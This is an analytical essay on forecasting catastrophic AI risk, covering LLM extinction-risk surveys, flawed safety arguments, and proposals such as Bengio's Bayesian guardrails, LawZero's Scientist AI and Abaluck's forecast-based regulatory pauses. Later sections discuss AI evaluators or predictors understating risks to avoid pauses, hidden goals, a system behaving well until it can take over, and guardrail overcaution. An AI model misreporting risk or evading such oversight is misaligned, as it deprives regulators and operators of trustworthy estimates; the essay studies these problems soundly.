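Language models would probably be very good at predicting each other's answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The question had no deadline, so the models' answers aren't directly comparable with AIRO's.

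Kauk doesn't treat the models' answers as independent judgments. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and the models may be repeating an average of what people have written. Models released after early March 2026 agreed with each other even more closely than older ones.

Four forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasts, according to the formula for effective sample size. At the same correlation, all 241 models would be worth only 1.25. Nobody has measured the correlation for catastrophe forecasts, because that would require outcomes. But AIRO's four models come from only two companies and can search the same web.

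AIRO's forecasts of 0.47%, 6% and 12.3% are also close to the AI experts' 2022 forecasts of 0.35%, 5% and 12%. This may be a coincidence, but the experts' numbers have been public for years, and the models may have copied them. The institute could test for this by removing pages with published risk estimates from the models' search results and seeing whether the forecasts change. That wouldn't remove what the models learned in training, and Kauk suggests withholding such estimates from the training data as well.

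Kauk did find some differences that copying doesn't obviously explain. The typical model's estimate rose from 7% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. More capable models may understand the danger better, or they may share a bias. The overshooting that Merrill and colleagues found is such a bias, and they measured capability with the Epoch index, which AIRO uses to choose its models. But the overshooting didn't appear when they scored forecasts for a single threshold, the kind AIRO asks for about catastrophes.

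### Looking for earlier signs

Another approach is to find earlier events that would change people's forecasts of a distant catastrophe. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They asked each person which events would substantially change their estimate, and then which further events would matter if those happened. They used the answers to write 75 questions with clear rules for deciding the outcome. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year.

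Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen. Their answers should satisfy

P(extinction) = P(extinction given the event) × P(event) + P(extinction given no event) × P(no event)

Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance and a nearer-term event a 10% chance, and would raise the 1% to 5% if the event happened. Then she must lower it to about 0.56% if the event doesn't happen. McCaslin and colleagues rated each question by its value of information, which is high if the answer is likely to change the forecast a lot. A question about an event that would change the forecast a lot but almost certainly won't happen gets a low rating.

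Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). But the most informative question overall, about whether AI will cause large-scale deaths and the response will be ineffective, provided only 6.3% of the maximum possible information. The ratings came from eight people, who had to make many difficult judgments quickly.

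The ratings measure how much forecasters think they would learn. When the questions resolve, researchers can check whether the events happened as often as predicted and whether the forecasters changed their minds as they said they would, but not whether the events have anything to do with extinction. If forecasters all expect smaller disasters before a catastrophe, but the real danger is a system that behaves well until it can take over, they will wrongly lower their estimates after each year without a small disaster.

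AIRO asks its own questions of this kind. In September 2026, the models' median forecast for the highest score on the Epoch index six months later was 176. Each model's forecast of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was about 1.4 times as high when it assumed a higher score that it gave only a 25% chance of being exceeded. Anyone can look up the actual score in March 2027 and check whether the models' catastrophe forecasts move in the predicted direction.

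Checks like this can also reveal that a forecast is out of date. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert in a study put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The typical forecaster expected models to match the team after 2030, but models had already done so when the researchers ran the test. The experts' 0.3% therefore rested partly on a mistaken belief about what AI could do, although the test didn't show that 1.5% was right.

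### Asking for very small probabilities

Forecasters with a reasonable sense of a risk may still be unable to put a number on it. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader pointed to a survey of the public from the tournament report. People who gave the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who gave percentages, which is the difference between 1 in 20 million and 5%.

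The commenters disagreed about the cause. One thought that people associate percentages with everyday events like elections, and odds with rare ones like winning the lottery. Another thought that the examples in the instructions probably mattered more than the format, because respondents had seen many very small probabilities. The second commenter proposed testing the two explanations by pairing percentages with examples of rare events and odds with examples of common ones.

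An employee of the institute, speaking personally, replied that the effect was probably smaller for experts, most of whom had thought about the subject before, and for superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. But the employee also said researchers had hardly studied forecasts of low probabilities. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would change estimates a thousandfold, far more than the roughly sixfold gap between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

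Comments in *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a discussion of the institute's research plans, suggest asking for answers in the form "1 in x", asking people to compare risks, and giving more weight to forecasters who handle small numbers well. Researchers could measure that skill with events whose probabilities they can calculate, such as a coin landing heads 20 times in a row (about one in a million). But someone who is good with small numbers could still be badly wrong about AI.

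A related problem is that language models' answers vary from one run to the next. In Kauk's study, only about 54% of the variation between single answers reflected lasting differences between models and their settings, and the rest was noise. Averaging five runs raised that share to 85%. Kauk used one English prompt and asked for a number between 0 and 1, so the study doesn't show whether the models would have given the same risks if asked for odds.

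### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation can give a tiny probability and still be a poor reason for believing that the risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

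P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster occurs is then one in a million, so the reader should believe that the risk is about a thousand times what the report calculated.

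A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues divide flaws into three types: a wrong theory, a model that leaves out something important, and a mistake in the calculations. In 1954, for example, American physicists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15 megatons because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

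Their main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists considered whether it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. They argued that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars, and calculated a risk of less than 2 in a billion per year. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

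The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even with a 1-in-10,000 chance that the reasoning was flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was, the risk would be 10⁻¹⁰, which is 10³⁰ times as high.

Ord and colleagues think the published safety case for the Large Hadron Collider was stronger than a single argument because it had three layers. The first is that any black holes the collider produced should evaporate. The second is that if they didn't evaporate, they should carry an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. The third is that if they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, the survival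 of dense stars shows that they would grow too slowly to matter. If each layer had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a million. But multiplying the chances is valid only if the layers don't share a flaw, as with separate versions of flight software.

### Replies to the argument

One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. By the same reasoning, doubt about an argument should lower an estimate that is close to 100%.

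Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. The reply is that no known mechanism connects pencils to disaster, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that this objection has little force for AI, because the claimed risks are far from tiny. It also argues that decision-makers without statistics often have to rely on rough expert judgments, since doing nothing is also a choice.

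Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their argument also applies to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is correct. The remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million still raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

The hardest number to justify is the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A mistake in the argument doesn't make the activity itself dangerous. In 2005, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark found a flaw in the argument that the New York collider was safe, but their corrected limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original. A reader who thought disaster extremely unlikely before seeing any safety report should return to that view after learning that the report is flawed, not move to one chance in a thousand.

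For AIRO, this reasoning matters most for the shortest forecast. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the models are badly mistaken, and that the risk would then be 1% within a year and 20% by 2050. The one-year estimate rises elevenfold, from 0.01% to 0.11%, while the 2050 estimate rises only from 6% to 7.4%. The models may already have allowed for errors in their own reasoning, in which case this correction would count the same doubt twice. But they can't allow for errors they tend to make but haven't detected.

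### Why survival is weak evidence

Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the inference that the Earth is safe because it has survived. Two hypothetical universes each start with a million inhabited planets. Natural collisions never destroy planets in the first universe, but have destroyed all but ten in the second. The people on those ten planets have had billions of years without a disaster, just like everyone in the first universe, so they can't tell from that record which universe they live in.

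Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the date when the Earth formed. If planets were often destroyed, most surviving planets with observers would be ones where intelligent life appeared early in the universe's history. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters are rare. This reasoning is controversial, and some philosophers would reply that a person is more likely to exist in a universe with more survivors, so being alive is already evidence of safety.

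The problem is most serious for extinction, which leaves nobody to record it. A forecaster who gives extinction a probability of zero will have the best score whenever anyone is alive to calculate it. But up to 90% of people would survive one of AIRO's catastrophes and could record it, so history is fairly reliable evidence about how often wars or diseases have killed a tenth of humanity. The record for AI is weak because systems as capable as today's have existed for only a short time, and the forecasts are about even more capable systems.

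## Proposals to let AI risk estimates decide what is allowed

Some researchers want AI risk estimates to determine what is allowed, even where nobody can check the estimates. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that estimates the chance that an AI agent's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if it is too high. The economist Jason Abaluck proposes that AI forecasters estimate the chance of disaster if an AI company carries on as planned, and that regulators pause the work if the chance is too high.

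### The most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of equally wise people with different theories of the world. One of them has the right theory, but nobody knows which. The committee's average estimate of a danger might be too low, but its highest estimate can't be lower than the right member's, so the committee can put an upper limit on the risk without finding out who is right.

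In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so the method weights each theory by its posterior, which is its prior probability after a Bayesian update on the data. Suppose an AI agent proposes an action and three theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.0001% |
| B | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| C | 0.1% | 50% |

The average risk, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.06%. The simplest cautious rule picks the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability, which is C, and uses its 50%. With enough data, this rule's estimate can't be too low, because the true theory will then have the highest posterior. If the rule picks a different theory, that theory must have a harm probability at least as high as the true theory's for its product to be as large.

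That proof assumes observations are independent draws from an unchanging source, which is unrealistic for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues prove another bound without this assumption. They rank the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and the theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm probability among the theories they keep. In the example, an α of 1% keeps A and B and gives a bound of 0.1%. Lowering α to 0.05% also keeps C and raises the bound to 50%.

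This bound holds for every action at every time, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

α < δ × (prior of the true theory)

It works because data produced by the true theory rarely lower that theory's probability by a large factor. There is at most a 1% chance that the true theory's posterior probability ever falls below a hundredth of its prior.

Suppose the true theory had a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the designers want the bound to hold with 99% probability. Then α must be below 1 in 100,000. An action can pass a risk limit of one in a million only if its risk is that low under every theory with a posterior of at least 1 in 100,000. The bound still has up to a 1% chance of failing at some point, and if it fails, the theorem does not limit the risk. Reducing that chance to one in a million requires an α below one in a billion, which admits many more theories under which the action is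 dangerous.

Designers also can't look up the true theory's prior without knowing which theory is true. If the system never considered the true theory, the guarantee no longer holds. In the paper's example, a coin is fair, but the system considers only the theories that it favours heads or that it favours tails. The system keeps switching between being almost certain of one theory and almost certain of the other.

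### Safety against usefulness

The researchers tested their guardrails in a simple game. In each of 10,000 rounds, an agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, learning about their rewards as it went. A reward above a set level caused an explosion that ended the round, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. The guardrails blocked any action whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeded a limit.

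With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The game had 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee required α below about 0.00005, and the theorem guaranteed nothing once α was above about 0.001.

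Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem. Some theories that remain consistent with the data, however much is collected, may still treat harmless actions as dangerous. One possible remedy is a human mentor who shows the agent which actions are safe. Bengio and colleagues also don't yet know how to calculate the posteriors efficiently or how to correct for a neural network's errors in estimating them.

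### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a guardrail from a "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts events but has no goals of its own. It would estimate the probability of various harms from an action, and people would decide how much risk to tolerate. LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing the system. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models.

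In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause harm, so the system withholds the answer.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define the rule more exactly. The system withholds an answer if

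ln(odds of harm if released) − ln(odds of harm if withheld) ≥ limit

This rule responds to relative increases in risk. An answer that raises the chance of harm from one in a billion to one in a million increases the log-odds by 6.9, while one that raises it from 10% to 11% increases them by 0.11. A limit of 1 would block the first answer and release the second, which adds 10,000 times as much risk. To avoid infinite values, the paper also replaces any probability below a chosen floor with the floor. If the floor is one in a million, the first answer no longer appears to add any risk.

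The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose answers would add too much risk even behind the guardrail:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group untrained predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that both are small, because serious harm would take many coordinated misjudgments, which training does not encourage.

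The paper illustrates this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make each error, independently, only one predictor in 10^20,000 makes all 10,000. The paper presents this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors can share a cause, as they did in separately written flight software, and one false belief about what is harmful to people could cause all 10,000 errors here. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. The paper notes that finding many dangerous predictors in tests could refute the claim that R is small, but that tests alone can't confirm it.

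The theorem also covers only hidden goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the theorem leaves out one-off unintentional mistakes. The theorem therefore can't show that an estimate of one in a million is correct. LawZero's research page listed no test of the guardrail in late November 2026.

### Pausing development because of a forecast

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) objects to rules that wait until a model has shown a dangerous ability, because tests may miss the ability or reveal it too late. Forecasts could lead regulators to act earlier.

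Under this proposal, a government agency or its contractor builds several forecasting systems on top of leading AI models. These evaluators can read the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each evaluator separately estimates the risk of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months, assuming current and planned work continues. If the estimated risk passes a threshold, regulators pause development and carry out a human audit. Work resumes once the forecast risk of resuming has stayed low for a fixed period.

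Each forecast needs a precise condition and outcome. In one of Abaluck's examples, the condition is that OpenAI releases a hypothetical GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The outcome is that the model contributes substantially to a biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029.

When Abaluck wrote the proposal in June 2026, the best models seemed about as accurate as the median member of the public and less accurate than superforecasters. The proposal therefore adds superforecasters' predictions until models catch up. A month later, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench.

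Abaluck does not treat general accuracy as proof that models can forecast catastrophes. Evaluators would first have to show that inside information lets them beat public forecasts of outcomes such as release dates and benchmark scores. They would then forecast events closer to a catastrophe, such as security incidents, or how much a new model can speed up the training of others. For example, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview made the training of a small neural network about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. But accuracy on such questions might be a poor guide to the accuracy of an evaluator's disaster forecasts, as in the 2022 tournament.

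### Many small permitted risks

If each action has an independent probability p of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Risk per action | 1,000 actions | 1 million actions | 1 billion actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 1% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 9.5% |

Even perfect estimates don't solve this problem. In the explosion game, one guardrail used the true theory, but explosions were still common when it allowed actions with a risk of up to 10%. If 25 actions each have a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion is 93%.

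A risk budget would help limit the total risk from many actions. To keep the total below 1% over a million actions, designers could allow each action a risk of at most one in 100 million. This works even if the risks are related, because the chance of at least one harm can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a budget in this way, but acknowledge that many acceptable releases could add up to an unacceptable risk, and that the safety of the whole series has to be checked or assumed separately. The budget also depends on the individual estimates. If they are ten times too low, the estimated total will be ten times too low as well.

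The total chance of any harm also depends on whether the actions' risks share a cause. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a shared software component has a flaw that makes every action harmful. After a million actions, the chance of any harm is still one in a million, but if the flaw exists, all million actions cause harm. The expected number of harms is one, the same as if the risks were independent.

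Abaluck's regulators make far fewer decisions, but they allow larger risks. Abaluck says that a 10% chance of extinction within a year, for example, would clearly require immediate action, but leaves the exact threshold for later work. If the risk stayed at 10% a year, extinction would be more likely than not within seven years. Abaluck also suggests that the overall risk score could be the highest of several separate risks. Ten independent risks of 1% each would then give a score of 1%, although the chance that at least one happens is 9.6%.

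### Outcomes that nobody sees

Both rules create selective labels, as medical screening does. If a guardrail blocks an action, nobody learns whether the action would have caused harm, so the guardrail's false alarms never appear in the record. An overcautious theory can persist indefinitely because the guardrail blocks the actions that would disprove it.

Blocking can also cause harm. For example, refusing to answer a medical question might leave a patient worse off. Bengio and colleagues say that their rule assumes withholding is the safe choice and that cases where it isn't need separate analysis.

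If a guardrail permitted three million independent actions and none caused harm, the rule of three would support a claim that their average risk is at most one in a million. Widely used AI agents could perform that many actions quickly, so operators could check the guardrail's estimates for harms that people would notice and report. They couldn't check its estimates for catastrophes this way, and a few permitted actions could be very dangerous even if the average risk were low.

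The forecasts in Abaluck's proposal apply only if development continues, so if one causes a pause, nobody can score it. Work then resumes only if the evaluators' forecast falls. Evaluators that wrongly consider a project dangerous could therefore keep it paused for years, even though the human audit might expose their mistake. Their forecasts of more frequent events would still provide some evidence about their general reliability.

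### Errors in the lowest estimates

A few badly underestimated risks among the permitted actions can add up to more than all the correctly estimated ones. Suppose a guardrail estimates a risk of one in a million for every permitted action, but one in 10,000 of these actions really has a 10% risk. The average risk is then about 1 in 100,000, roughly ten times the estimate. A safety report that may contain a flawed argument has the same problem. The problem gets worse if an agent proposes many versions of an action until one passes, because the guardrail is more likely to have underestimated the risk of that version than of the others.

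The explosion game had errors of this kind. With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. It overestimated risk more often than the theorem required, but mostly for less dangerous actions.

Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that people can trust a Scientist AI's confident answers because it may withhold what it knows but won't lie. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.) But a system can honestly report a mistaken estimate.

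The 2026 safety case addresses confident errors with a standard it calls epistemic caution. A predictor fails this standard if it gives a probability below ρ/2 when the ideal Bayesian answer from the same data is above ρ, or makes the equivalent mistake near 100%. The paper proves that such failures become rare with enough training, assuming that the predictor's answers converge on the ideal ones. For a ρ of one in a million, the proof requires the predictor's answers to be within half a millionth of the ideal ones on nearly all questions, and it doesn't show how much training that would take. The ideal answer can also be wrong if the data are misleading. Bengio and colleagues recommend wide safety margins and withholding answers when the predictor is uncertain.

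Small errors matter less under Abaluck's proposal if the threshold is fairly high. AIRO's one-year forecast was 0.01%, so the true risk would have to be 100 times as high to reach a threshold of 1%. But a forecaster that misses the main way a disaster could happen might easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

### Reasons to misreport

A forecaster who can influence an event has a reason to give a false forecast. LawZero's example is a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. Similarly, a predictor with the goal of helping an agent succeed could understate the risks of the agent's actions.

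LawZero proposes training the predictor on a fixed set of data and never rewarding it for the consequences of its answers. Developers may add later events to the data for a new predictor, but may not choose between predictors based on what happened after people used them. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers when someone asks.

This removes an obvious incentive to misreport, but it doesn't prove that the predictor has no goals. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden goal could still arise by accident, but argue that this is unlikely because C and R are small. They also recognize that some of the information a predictor has learned may never appear in its answers.

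Abaluck's evaluators start from existing commercial models, which don't have this kind of training. Their forecasts could stop the work of the companies that built the models, or of those companies' rivals. Abaluck recommends using evaluators from several sources, not telling companies which ones regulators use, and severely penalizing companies that hide information. These measures make deliberate bias harder but don't prevent errors that all the evaluators share.

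Scoring alone gives evaluators little reason to be honest about small probabilities. Suppose work must pause if the estimated risk exceeds 1%, and an evaluator believes the risk is 2%. Reporting 0.9% avoids a pause and worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.00012. Reporting a very high risk doesn't hurt its score if the report causes a pause, because nobody can then score the forecast. Scoring the evaluator on other questions would discourage it from misstating every risk, but not from misstating risks only when the forecast decides whether work continues.

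### Compared with human judgment

People can't review every action an AI agent takes, so even a badly calibrated guardrail could prevent many accidents. It only has to distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones, which developers can test on examples of known danger. Suppose that out of a million actions, 100 each have a 10% chance of causing harm and the rest are safe. Without a guardrail, about ten harms would occur. A guardrail that blocks 90% of the dangerous actions and 1% of the safe ones would reduce this to about one, but it would also block about 10,000 safe actions. The benefit could disappear if operators trusted the guardrail's low risk estimates enough to drop other checks or give agents riskier work.

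The argument for using AI forecasts in regulation is that officials have to decide what to allow anyway, and nobody can verify human forecasts of catastrophe either. Abaluck argues that evaluators could use private information, update their forecasts frequently and cover questions that attract too few bets for a useful market price. Regulators could also use the forecasts to weigh the risks of AI against the benefits of allowing it.

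I find this argument convincing when a forecast leads to extra scrutiny, because a mistakenly high forecast would cause an unnecessary audit and perhaps a costly delay. But if officials skip an audit because of a mistakenly low forecast, they could allow the disaster they were trying to prevent. Abaluck says the forecasts should not replace other safety measures. Under the proposal, though, companies would need authorization only for training runs and releases above a specified forecast risk, so a low forecast would let them go ahead without it.
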